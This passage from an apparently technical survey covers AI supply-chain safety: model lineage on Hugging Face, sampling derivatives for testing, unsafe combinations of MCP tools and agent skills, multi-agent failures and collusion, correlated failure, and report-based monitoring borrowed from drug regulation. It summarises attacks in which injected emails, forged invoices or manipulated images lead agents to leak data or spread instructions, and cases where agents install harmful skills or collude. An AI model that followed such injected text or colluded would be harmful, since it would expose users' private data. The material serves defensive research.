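Only 43 of the 419 child models had flags of their own, but that is probably an undercount. Nguyen and colleagues examined one flagged text classifier with 24 children. Four had moved to safetensors and the other 20 had kept the older format, but the database hadn't scanned most of those 20. A child that kept the older format doesn't necessarily contain its parent's malicious commands, because fine-tuning software normally loads the parent's parameters and writes a new file. The commands would run on the fine-tuner's computer but might not reach the child.

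Most flagged models don't seem to have inherited the problem. Of the 3,765 with a named parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. A clean scan of the base model would therefore have been little use as a check on its derivatives, so a registry needs to scan every derivative's own files.

### A few base models with many descendants

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* that 161 base models accounted for 98,436 of 109,211 models, or 90.1%. They started with the 2,975 models that 3,859 applications used directly, then followed fine-tuning links to those models' ancestors and descendants. This method mostly finds members of large model families, so the figure doesn't apply to Hugging Face as a whole.

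Chen and colleagues surveyed all 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025 and found that 69% had no recorded relatives. The ten largest families contained 173,593 models, about 10% of the total. So descent is concentrated, but much less than we would expect from the 90% figure.

The models with recorded relatives matter more than their number suggests, since they received 88% of all downloads. Their concentration makes monitoring easier, because someone who watches a few hundred base models can warn the publishers of a large share of derivatives when a problem appears. One repair can sometimes work for a whole family. Han and Takahashi used an instruct model to compute a small parameter change that strengthens refusals, then added it to that model's relatives without retraining. This raised the Llama group's average safety score by about 8.5 points. In the Qwen group, the gains came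 with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests and a larger loss of general ability.

The same concentration makes shared failures larger. The largest family Chen and colleagues found had 32,554 members, descended from Qwen1.5-0.5B. If each member had an independent 1% chance of a certain defect, about 326 would have it, and the number would rarely fall outside the range of 290 to 362. If instead the base model had a 1% chance of having the defect and passing it to every descendant, the expected number would still be 326, but the actual number would be either zero or 32,554. Many systems could then fail together, and deleting the base model from the hub wouldn't remove the copies.

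It is still unclear how much related models have in common. Laufer and colleagues analysed the metadata of 1.86 million models and found that members of the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. Siblings were more alike than parents and children, which suggests that publishers tend to change a base model in similar ways. But the metadata covers attributes such as licences, languages and tasks, not how the models behave.

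### The claim that 96% of models have bad metadata

Warning the users of a base model's descendants requires knowing which models those are. Chen and colleagues checked the metadata of 378 models, drawn at random from the 24,686 most downloaded text-generation models, and found at least one problem in 363 of them (96%). *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly says the study found a missing or incorrect critical metadata field in 96% of the 1.82 million models it mapped.

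The sample supports conclusions only about popular text-generation models on Hugging Face. The 96% figure also combines problems that differ greatly in importance. Chen and colleagues checked five fields: licence, performance results, prompt template, training data and parent model. Performance results were missing for 83% of the sample.

The figures on parents are more useful for tracing lineage. Of the 177 models that named a parent, 172 named the right one. Of the 201 that named none, 79 did have one. The records therefore correctly identified the parents of 172 of 251 true derivatives, or 68.5%. A monitor can usually trust a recorded parent but can't treat a blank field as evidence that a model has no parent.

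*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model tag on only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models, although original base models don't need one. Chen and colleagues estimated that deletions of base models make about 528 descendants untraceable every week. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed 50 publishers and 95 users of models and found that under 32% traced lineage beyond the immediate parent.

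### How to test lineage without records

If the freelancer had left the parent field blank, an investigator could start with the model's configuration file, which describes its architecture. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combines this file with any available tags to fill in missing metadata. Many unrelated models share an architecture, though, so the file mainly narrows down the possible parents.

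The next step is to compare the models' parameters. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters and often stays close to them, whereas two models that start from different random values usually end up with very different parameters, even if their training data overlap. But heavy fine-tuning or deliberate pruning (deleting some parameters) can hide the resemblance, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent can resemble each other even though neither is the other's parent.

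Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, add a test of behaviour. Let *θ_P* be the parameters of the suspected parent, *θ_C* those of the suspected child, and *θ_0* the values from which the parent's own training began. The method constructs a third model to represent what fine-tuning changed:

*θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C*

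The investigator runs all three models on the same test inputs and converts their responses into vectors, or lists of numbers. If the child descends from the parent, the child's vector and the third model's vector should add up to roughly the parent's. The investigator accepts the relationship if the match exceeds a chosen threshold.

Shang and colleagues designed the method for disputes in which someone fine-tunes a stolen model and denies it, or falsely claims to have made the parent of a successful model. They prove that a true child must satisfy the relationship, but not that every model satisfying it is a true child, so failing the test is stronger evidence against a parent-child link than passing is for one. The method also needs both models' parameters and the parent's starting values, which an outside monitor may not be able to get.

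### Sampling by family and weighting by use

Nobody can test every derivative, but a monitor can estimate how much use goes to unsafe ones by testing a *stratified sample*. The monitor divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. Each large family is a stratum, and all other models form one more. Within a stratum, the monitor draws models at random in proportion to their use, so a model with twice the downloads is twice as likely to be drawn. A popular model may be drawn more than once, and it counts each time.

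The estimated share of use that goes to unsafe models, and the variance of that estimate, are:

*p = Σ W_h p_h*

*Var(p) = Σ W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h*

*W_h* is stratum *h*'s share of all use, *p_h* is the unsafe share of the models drawn from it, and *n_h* is the number of draws. (With small samples, *n_h* − 1 is a better divisor.) Suppose a monitor draws 100 models from each of three strata:

| Stratum | Share of use | Unsafe in sample | Contribution to estimate | Contribution to variance |
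|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% | 4 of 100 | 2% | 0.000096 |
| Family B | 30% | 10 of 100 | 3% | 0.000081 |
| All other models | 20% | 30 of 100 | 6% | 0.000084 |
| Total | 100% | 44 of 300 | 11% | 0.000261 |

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 14%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 44 out of 300, or 14.7%, which is too high because the sample contains too many models from the little-used third group. A simple sample of 300 models drawn in proportion to use, ignoring families, would have a standard error of 1.8 points. Stratifying makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise here, but it gives a separate estimate for each family.

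Missing lineage records do little harm to this method. A derivative with no recorded parent goes into the stratum for other models, which makes the figures for its true family less accurate. The overall estimate stays unbiased as long as every model belongs to exactly one stratum.

Errors in the weights are more serious, because the variance doesn't reflect them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. They counted at most one download per user per day, and for many analyses they included only downloads within a year of a model's release. Even a careful download count can't show how often people run a model afterwards. The monitor must also correct each *p_h* for detector error, and should fix the temperature and the threshold for "unsafe" before testing.

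Use is concentrated in few enough models to make part of the monitoring manageable. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. These lists contained 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A monitor could test every model in a group like this and sample the rest, so that only the sampled part would add sampling error.

### When a test of the base model is enough

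Test results for a base model apply fully to an exact copy, and anyone can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing hashes. The results are also fairly good evidence about lightly quantized versions. Chen and colleagues studied only four sets of quantized models, but found that the 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly had risks similar to the base model's. The 2-bit versions changed more, and the paper's summary contradicts its detailed results on whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, became more or less successful.

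The best argument for relying on the base model's test for fine-tuned models is that testing them all would waste effort, since most models on Hugging Face get so little use. A registry could instead test a random sample of derivatives made by the same method and measure how far their scores fall below the base model's. It could then apply the base result to untested derivatives, with a margin for the usual drop. The sample would need to be large, because even if 16 randomly chosen adapters all stayed within the margin, up to 17% of such adapters could still fall outside it (at 95% confidence).

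A fine-tuned model's similarity to its base model doesn't reliably predict its safety. Han and Takahashi compared the internal patterns associated with refusals in each derivative and its base model. Sushi-Coder had one of the largest overall declines in the study, even though its pattern was nearly identical to its base model's.

A bad result for a base model is more informative than a good one. If the base model gives a dangerous drug dose, the clinic should assume its own version makes the same error until a test shows otherwise. If the base model refuses 90% of harmful medical requests, the clinic knows only how its model behaved before fine-tuning. Whatever the law requires of people who modify models, the clinic should test its own version's refusals, its answers about doses and its willingness to answer ordinary patients. A benchmark like the one Fraser and colleagues used has only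 440 requests, so cost is a weak reason for a clinic with one model to skip testing it before patients use it.

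## Safe components that are unsafe together

The clinic's tests of its own fine-tuned model cover only one part of its assistant. Even if the model passes those tests and every tool passes review, the whole assistant can still be unsafe, because some harms take two components to produce. Checking components separately is enough for some other properties. For example, if no component contains malware, neither does the assistant.

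Suppose one tool reads files on the user's computer and another posts text to the web. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, because the file reader can't send anything and the posting tool has nothing private to post. But an assistant with both tools can publish a confidential contract, either by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page. Neither tool has a bug for its author to fix.

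Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the problem formally. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that a system with those capabilities can reach. Let *r* be reading private files, *p* posting to the web and *d* disclosing private data, where disclosure requires both *r* and *p*:

*cl({r}) = {r}, cl({p}) = {p}, cl({r, p}) = {r, p, d}*

If *d* is forbidden, each tool is safe alone but the pair is unsafe. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics isn't new, and the proof doesn't show how often real combinations go wrong. The most practical idea is the minimal unsafe set, a set of capabilities that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one is removed. A configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains one of these sets, so an operator can check it against a list of them. Compiling the complete list may take impractically long if there are many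 rules.

### The search for tool chains in 10,121 MCP servers

In November 2026, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, reported a search for unsafe combinations in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, which they had collected between April and July 2025. They looked for tool chains, in which one tool produces something that a later tool uses. Their program, SCAN-MCP, works in five steps:

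1. **Find the code.** It locates the code behind each tool. This failed for about 11% of the tools.
2. **Summarize each tool.** A language model lists where outside input enters the tool and which sensitive operations the tool performs, such as running commands or sending data.
3. **Link the tools.** For every ordered pair of tools on the same server, the model judges whether one could feed or enable the other.
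4. **Filter the chains.** Fixed rules keep chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation.
5. **Write a report.** The model drafts a test with a visible effect, such as a new file appearing.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 18,701 involving a single tool and 8,422 involving a chain. To see how many were correct, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them in an isolated sandbox.

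| Type of report | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 | 81% |
| Tool chain | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Total | 150 | 124 | 83% |

They then ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, and the harmful effect didn't occur in any of the 19 cases. The harm therefore seemed to depend on the combination of tools. One chain, on a browser-automation server, could send a private file to a hostile website even though each tool did an ordinary browser job. The vendor first called the problem out of scope but fixed it about two weeks later.

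The sample shows unsafe chains exist in ordinary published servers. Nine of the 100 servers had at least one confirmed chain, which suggests that at least 4% to 16% of the servers in the collection did. The sample doesn't show how many of the 8,422 chain reports are correct. At the collection's average rate, 100 servers would have produced about 83 chain reports, but the sample produced only 20. None of the 20 came from servers with 50 or more tools, which account for 31% of all chain reports. Multiplying 8,422 by 95% would therefore assume that SCAN-MCP is just as accurate on large servers, where nobody has checked it.

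SCAN-MCP also misses chains. When the researchers switched off some of its filters, they confirmed eight more chains in the same 100 servers, so the full version had found at most 19 of 27. The analysts called the tools themselves, so the tests don't show how often an AI agent would follow such a chain, or whether any attacker has used one.

The search also covered only chains within a single server. The bookkeeper's mailbox and bank servers have different publishers, so SCAN-MCP would have examined each one separately and missed any danger in using them together.

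### Why nobody can test every combination

The 90,200 tools form about 4.07 billion pairs (90,200 × 90,199 / 2). At one second per test, one machine would need 129 years to test them all. The tools also form about 122 trillion groups of three. Every new tool adds another 90,200 pairs, and whenever a tool changes, every pair that includes it would need to be tested again.

Zha and colleagues avoided most of this work by only considering combinations of tools on the same server. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, and so at most 72 ordered pairs each. Asking a model to judge a pair cost them about $0.0004, so screening all 8.1 billion ordered pairs across servers would cost about $3.3 million. A large company could afford that, but it would get a model's guesses rather than test results. At the same price per group, screening the groups of three would cost about $50 billion.

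Most pairs of these tools will never be installed in the same assistant. A company that uses 40 tools has only 780 pairs to test, and a marketplace could start with the combinations its users install most often. To identify those combinations, it would need data on what people install together or records of what agents do, and either would reveal something about its users.

A tester can sample rarer combinations. *SkillFuzz* (2026) adapts fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. It varies the set of skills given to an agent and examines the agent's plans, because two skills together can lead to actions that are in neither skill's instructions.

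### The model is part of the combination

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of skills with nine models in simulated environments. In each of 150 cases, one skill could only find something, such as a device or a file permission, and the other could change it. The table shows how often five of the models caused harm on a neutrally worded task when they had only the second skill and when they had both.

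| Model | Second skill only | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Across all nine models, the average share of harmful trials rose from 1.4% with single skills to 33.6% with two skills together. The single-skill figure is low partly because the scoring counted a trial as harmful only if the agent changed the same thing that the first skill had found. The differences between models are more informative, because the same two skills were almost harmless with one model and nearly always harmful with another. A tester who approves a pair of skills has therefore approved it only for the models tested.

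A skill meant to improve safety can also contribute to harm. In another part of the study, five models installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of trials when asked directly, but in 83.9% of trials after a security-review skill had endorsed the installation.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers asked six models to download and run a suspicious program, and varied only which skills the models had. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, but in only 11 of 18 with a pair the researchers had classed as dangerous. However, the models didn't need the skills, because the request spelled out the harmful action and the researchers judged only the models' written answers. In Xie and colleagues' test, the agent needed one skill to find a target and the other to act on it. The two results are compatible if the components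 determine what an agent can do and the model influences whether the agent does it.

### Grouping tools by capability

Checking combinations is much easier if a reviewer describes each component by what it can do. Wang and colleagues used eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over the network and using credentials. Eight yes-or-no labels give 256 possible profiles and 32,896 pairs of profiles, however many components there are. The researchers listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data.

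They applied this method to 1,520 ClawHub skills. In 869 of them, a single skill already had a forbidden combination. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, of which 22.25% had a forbidden combination across the two skills. A human auditor, helped by two language models, checked 200 of the matches and judged many to be false alarms. After weighting the results by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks. They also estimated that about 4% of the pairs were risky, though this relies on an extra assumption about pairs that match several forbidden combinations.

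Even at 4%, someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have about two risky pairs out of 45. But the estimate depends on one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding. The labels are also unreliable. The program assigned them by searching for telltale words and code, and its labels for file reading agreed with a language model's barely more often than expected by chance.

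*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, a program meant to reduce false alarms by linking two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and pass it to the second. Among 1,062 popular ClawHub skills, coarse risk labels produced 829,462 links, while KnotScryer produced 13 candidate chains. All 13 worked in at least one test attack.

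However, KnotScryer probably misses most of the dangerous combinations. The researchers also tested 500 random links from the coarse method, and 40.8% worked with one of the three agent programs. If the sample is representative, about 340,000 of the coarse links would work with that program. KnotScryer is therefore useful for finding combinations to fix, but a combination it doesn't report may still be dangerous.

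KnotScryer found 612 chains in a larger set of 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean. Attacks on these chains succeeded in 79.2% of tests across nine pairings of agent program and model. The attacker could choose text the agent would read, such as an incoming email, and had up to two attempts, so the figure doesn't measure an ordinary user's chance of being attacked.

### Limiting what can meet in one session

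An application can also prevent dangerous combinations without knowing which tools are involved. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts MCP tools by whether they can take in outside content, collect private data or disclose that data. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". An application could allow any two of them in a session but not all three.

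The bookkeeper's assistant has all three, since it reads invoices from strangers, sees bank transactions and sends email. The firm could split the work into two sessions:

- One session reads the mailbox but can't send anything. It passes on only a supplier number, an amount and a date.
- The other session matches those values to bank transactions and has no access to email.

A forged invoice could then no longer make the assistant email bank records to a stranger. The invoice could still contain a false amount, so a person would need to approve payments. The bookkeeper would also have to answer suppliers' questions by hand, which is a loss if saving that work was the reason for buying the assistant.

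The host application, which runs the model and its tools, is a natural place to enforce such limits. As Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, it has access to both the tool definitions and the state of the system before anything irreversible happens. Wang and colleagues' check of a newly installed skill against the existing ones takes less than a millisecond. But forbidden combinations are so common that users may stop reading the warnings, as they do with frequent requests for consent.

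Partial limits may not be enough. OpenClaw routes some skill calls through a gateway and blocks certain network requests, but 71.7% of Li and colleagues' attacks still succeeded on it. The success rates on two programs without these protections were 80.0% and 86.0%. The host may also not know everything a session connects to. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes servers that pass requests on to other servers, so a user who trusts one may be relying on another without knowing it.

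### Harm from interacting agents

Whole agents can also be safe alone and harmful together. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant starts negotiating late fees with suppliers' agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the possible failures into three types:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. Two of the firm's own agents might each pay the same invoice.
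- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The firm's agent might withhold payment while the supplier's agent withholds goods, though both businesses would prefer a compromise.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they should compete. Two suppliers' agents might keep their late fees high.

All of these failures can happen without a malicious agent or a faulty tool. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that wouldn't spread misinformation on their own but amplify a false belief as a group.

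Small errors can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a tester checking only one rewrite might accept. Current models would probably lose less each time, but the total loss can still be large if the chain is long enough.

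Attacks can spread in a similar way. In simulations that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during routine exchanges. Testing one agent with ordinary images wouldn't have revealed this.

More recent experiments have found group failures without an attacker. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for shared resources, handed work to one another and made collective decisions. The groups reproduced familiar failures of human societies without being instructed to. Such experiments show what can happen in the arrangements tested, but not how often agents fail when strangers publish them and connect them in other ways.

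### Correlated failure

Agents can also fail together without communicating, for example, when a whole model family inherits a defect. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each fails on 1% of days, an average of ten fail each day, whether the failures are independent or shared.

If a company runs 1,000 agents and each fails on an average of one day in 100, the company should expect an average of 10 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number will usually be between 4 and 17, and it will exceed 30 on fewer than one day in 10 million. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. A company with enough staff to handle 30 failures a day would cope easily with independent failures but not with the shared one.

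Most real cases are somewhere in between. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the number of failures is:

*Var = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]*

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. Testing a single agent can't reveal this increase, because each agent has a 1% failure rate in every row.

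Measured correlations between AI systems are often much higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone.

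Using models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But these figures exaggerate how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models can agree more than expected just because some questions are easy and others hard. A monitor should compare models on tasks of similar difficulty before concluding that they share a flaw.

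Interaction and correlated failure need different remedies. Cutting the connections between agents stops a false claim from spreading, but it does not fix a flaw they all share. For shared flaws, Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models and releasing updates gradually. Variety takes deliberate effort because standard training often fails to produce it, even though many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about individual people, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

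### What component checks still contribute

Only the people who deploy a system know its full configuration, so it is partly right to argue that registries should stop approving components and that only whole deployed systems should count as safe or unsafe.

But checking components individually still finds many problems, and one check can serve every user. Of the 124 problems that Zha and colleagues confirmed, 105 involved a single tool. It would be wasteful for thousands of firms to rediscover these by testing their own assistants.

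Checking components individually can also break some of the dangerous chains. Of the 612 chains that Li and colleagues found, 522 contained at least one skill that a scanner from Cisco rated unsafe. The scanner rated every skill safe in 84 chains, and its ratings for the other six were incomplete. Removing the flagged skills would have broken most of the chains, but this partly depends on how many skills the scanner flags overall. A scanner that flagged 60% of skills at random would flag at least one skill in 84% of two-skill chains.

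Tests of whole systems also rely on information about components. A firm can't enforce a rule against combining private data with web access unless it knows which tools provide each. When a component changes, the firm can use a record of the component's versions to find which systems to retest.

Registries could therefore attach conditions to their approvals. A reviewer might approve the student's bank server for looking up transactions, but only in sessions that can't send data outside the firm. The bookkeeper's firm would then have to check that its assistant meets that condition, and test the few combinations it uses.

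## Finding harm through user reports

Some harms will appear only once people use a component, however carefully registries and firms have checked it. Users can report what went wrong, and whoever collects the reports can look for patterns that no single user could see. Drug regulators have long experience of this in *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, especially after they go on sale.

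### Why drug trials miss rare side effects

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

Patients in ordinary life also differ from those in trials. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for sale, many more people take it, including more who have other illnesses or take other medicines (FDA, 2024).

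Tests of AI components have the same two limits. A tester who runs the bookkeeper's mailbox server on 3,000 emails would probably miss a fault that affects one email in 10,000. The tester also can't try the server alongside every component that customers will install with it.

### How regulators collect reports

Companies must send the FDA certain kinds of reports, while patients and doctors mostly report voluntarily. A patient can write to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run a separate system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Doctors and nurses must report some events that follow a vaccination.

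The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's medicines regulator, asks people to report a suspected side effect even if they aren't sure the medicine caused it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). This brings in many reports of coincidences, but few patients can prove what made them ill, so a regulator that required proof would receive few reports.

In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system to replace seven databases, in which it had processed about 6 million reports a year on products from drugs to pet food. Drug reports had gone into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which researchers have used for many studies. FAERS follows an international format and uses terms from a standard medical dictionary, so a computer can count "threw up" and "vomiting" as the same event.

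The most useful reports also describe the case in detail, including when the symptoms began, which tests the doctors did and how the patient fared. If something important is missing, a reviewer can contact the person who sent the report. For the first three years after a new drug's approval, reviewers generally screen all new reports about it every week. After that, they check weekly for events of particular concern and run a statistical search of all the reports at least once a year.

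### The difference between a signal and proof

A *signal* is a pattern in reports or other data that suggests a product may cause harm and justifies an investigation. It doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. Someone who has a heart attack a week after starting a new drug might have had it anyway, or another medicine might have caused it.

The FDA publishes a list of potential signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that listing a drug doesn't mean the FDA has found that it causes the suspected harm, and isn't advice to stop taking it. Reviewers then study the individual cases, the medical literature and data on how many people use the drug. They may decide that no action is necessary, require a new warning, ask for more data or have the drug taken off the market.

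At this stage, an investigator who has a skill's files can run them in a sandbox baited with fake passwords and may confirm the cause within hours. A doctor, by contrast, can rarely give a patient the suspected drug again to see whether it causes another heart attack. Rerunning the component works less well for a remote server, because the publisher may have changed it since the harm occurred.

### How to measure disproportionate reporting

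A regulator that receives millions of reports can't rely on reviewers to notice patterns by reading them. It also can't calculate how often a drug causes harm, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without being harmed. It can instead use a *disproportionality analysis* to check whether a kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products.

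Suppose a registry has received 100 reports about component X, and 20 of them concern lost credentials, such as stolen passwords. It has 20,000 reports about all other components, 400 of which concern lost credentials.

| | Lost credentials | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 80 | 100 |
| All other components | *c* = 400 | *d* = 19,600 | 20,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the share for X by the share for the other components:

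*PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.20 / 0.02 = 10*

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

*ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20 / 80) / (400 / 19,600) = 12.25*

The PRR is easier to explain, while the ROR fits better into some statistical models. Their values are close when the harm makes up a small share of both sets of reports. A value near 1 for either means that the harm makes up about the same share of X's reports as of the other reports.

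The standard error of the ROR's natural logarithm is √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), which is 0.255 here, so the 95% confidence interval for the ROR runs from about 7.4 to 20.2. X easily meets the common rule used in *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs taken together. The study flags a side effect only if there are at least three reports of it and the lower end of the 95% interval is above 1.

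A PRR of 10 doesn't mean that X is ten times as likely to lose a user's credentials. Suppose another component has as many users as X and has also lost 20 people's credentials, but it crashes constantly, which adds another 980 reports. Lost credentials make up only 2% of its reports, and its PRR is about 1. Its users are just as likely as X's to lose their credentials, but the crash reports lower its PRR. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that people misuse these ratios to infer causes or calculate how common a side effect is, and that this can cause unjustified alarm.

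The PRR also depends on which components are used for comparison. Many components never handle credentials, so a bank server will have a high PRR for lost credentials against them even if it protects credentials unusually well. If lost credentials make up 10% of reports about components that do handle credentials, X's PRR against that group is only 2. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) reports that analysing subgroups, such as age groups or regions, found more true side effects with fewer false alarms in large international databases. Subgroup analysis may not help in small databases, because each group has too few reports.

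### False alarms from small counts

Component Z is new and has only one report, which is about lost credentials. If reports about lost credentials make up 2% of the database, the expected number for Z is 1 × 2% = 0.02. One report is 50 times that, but it could easily be a coincidence.

*Shrinkage* pulls ratios based on few reports back towards 1. One simple method, which *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors* uses for heart problems among people taking stomach-acid drugs, adds 0.5 to both numbers:

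*shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)*

| Component | Reports | Lost credentials | Expected at 2% | Observed / expected | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Y | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 2.9 |

Z had the highest ratio before shrinkage and has the lowest afterwards. More elaborate methods use Bayesian statistics, starting from the assumption that the product and the harm are unrelated and moving away from it as reports accumulate. The drawback is a delay in detection, since a malicious component with only one or two reports will look much like a harmless one that was unlucky.

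### False alarms from thousands of comparisons

A registry that checked 5,000 components for 20 kinds of harm would have to test 100,000 pairs. Even if no component were worse than any other, about 2.5% of 95% confidence intervals would lie entirely above 1 by chance, which could mean up to 2,500 false alarms. If the method also found 40 of 50 real problems, fewer than 2% of the alarms would then be correct. The true number of false alarms would be lower, because many pairs would have fewer than three reports.

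The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100,000 pairs at 5%, each test would have to flag an ordinary component only once in 2 million times. X would still be flagged, since the lower limit for its ROR would be about 3.5. Y wouldn't, because its lower limit would fall from 3.4 to 0.5, even though lost credentials make up the same share of its reports as of X's.

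Monitors who can tolerate some false alarms often instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. A registry might accept a rate of 50% for alarms about stolen credentials, where missing a real case is harmful, but only 10% for crashes. FDA reviewers similarly use lower thresholds for serious events and for products they know less about.

According to EMA's guideline, the thresholds affect performance far more than the choice between ratios such as the PRR and ROR. To reduce false alarms, EMA prefers raising the minimum number of reports to raising the minimum ratio, because regulators using a high minimum ratio could miss a drug that only moderately raises the rate of a common problem. EMA also advises regulators to test a method on their own database, since performance varies with the products and changes over time. A registry should therefore test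 the drug regulators' thresholds on known malicious and harmless components before adopting them.

### Missing, prompted and duplicate reports

Most side effects go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median underreporting rate was 94%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, which also summarizes the review. Across that range, 100 reports to a regulator could represent anywhere from 560 to 5,000 cases.

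If people underreport every kind of harm at the same rate, the PRR stays about the same, because all four cells of the table shrink by the same proportion. But there are fewer reports to analyze. If users report 6% of thefts, it takes about 50 victims to produce the three reports that many analyses require. Password theft may be even harder to detect than drug side effects, because victims may not notice it for months or may not connect it with the assistant.

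Publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose X had 100 reports, with the usual 2% about lost credentials. Then a popular blog wrongly accuses X of theft, and 18 users who had ignored an old password problem report it. Now 20 of 118 reports are about lost credentials, and the PRR rises to 8.5 even though X hasn't changed. A monitor can check whether the increase began before or after the news, and whether the new reports describe recent events.

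Duplicate reports can also create a false signal, and the FDA says its drug database contains many of them. If a bookkeeper, the firm's IT contractor and the application's developer each report the same theft, that single incident satisfies the three-report rule. Duplicates are easier to find when each report includes the exact time of the incident and the component's version.

Another problem, *masking*, occurs when one product's reports raise the background rate so much that other dangerous products look normal. Suppose a large malware campaign through another component adds 2,500 reports to the registry, including 2,000 about lost credentials. Among reports for all components except X, the share about lost credentials rises from 2% to 10.7%, and X's PRR falls from 10 to 1.9, although X is no safer. The usual solution is to remove the dominant component's reports and recalculate the ratios.

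### When users can't name the component

FDA reviewers often have trouble identifying the product in a report, even though patients can usually read the drug's name on the packet. People who took a generic often report the better-known brand name, and they may not know which company made their version if several make the same generic.

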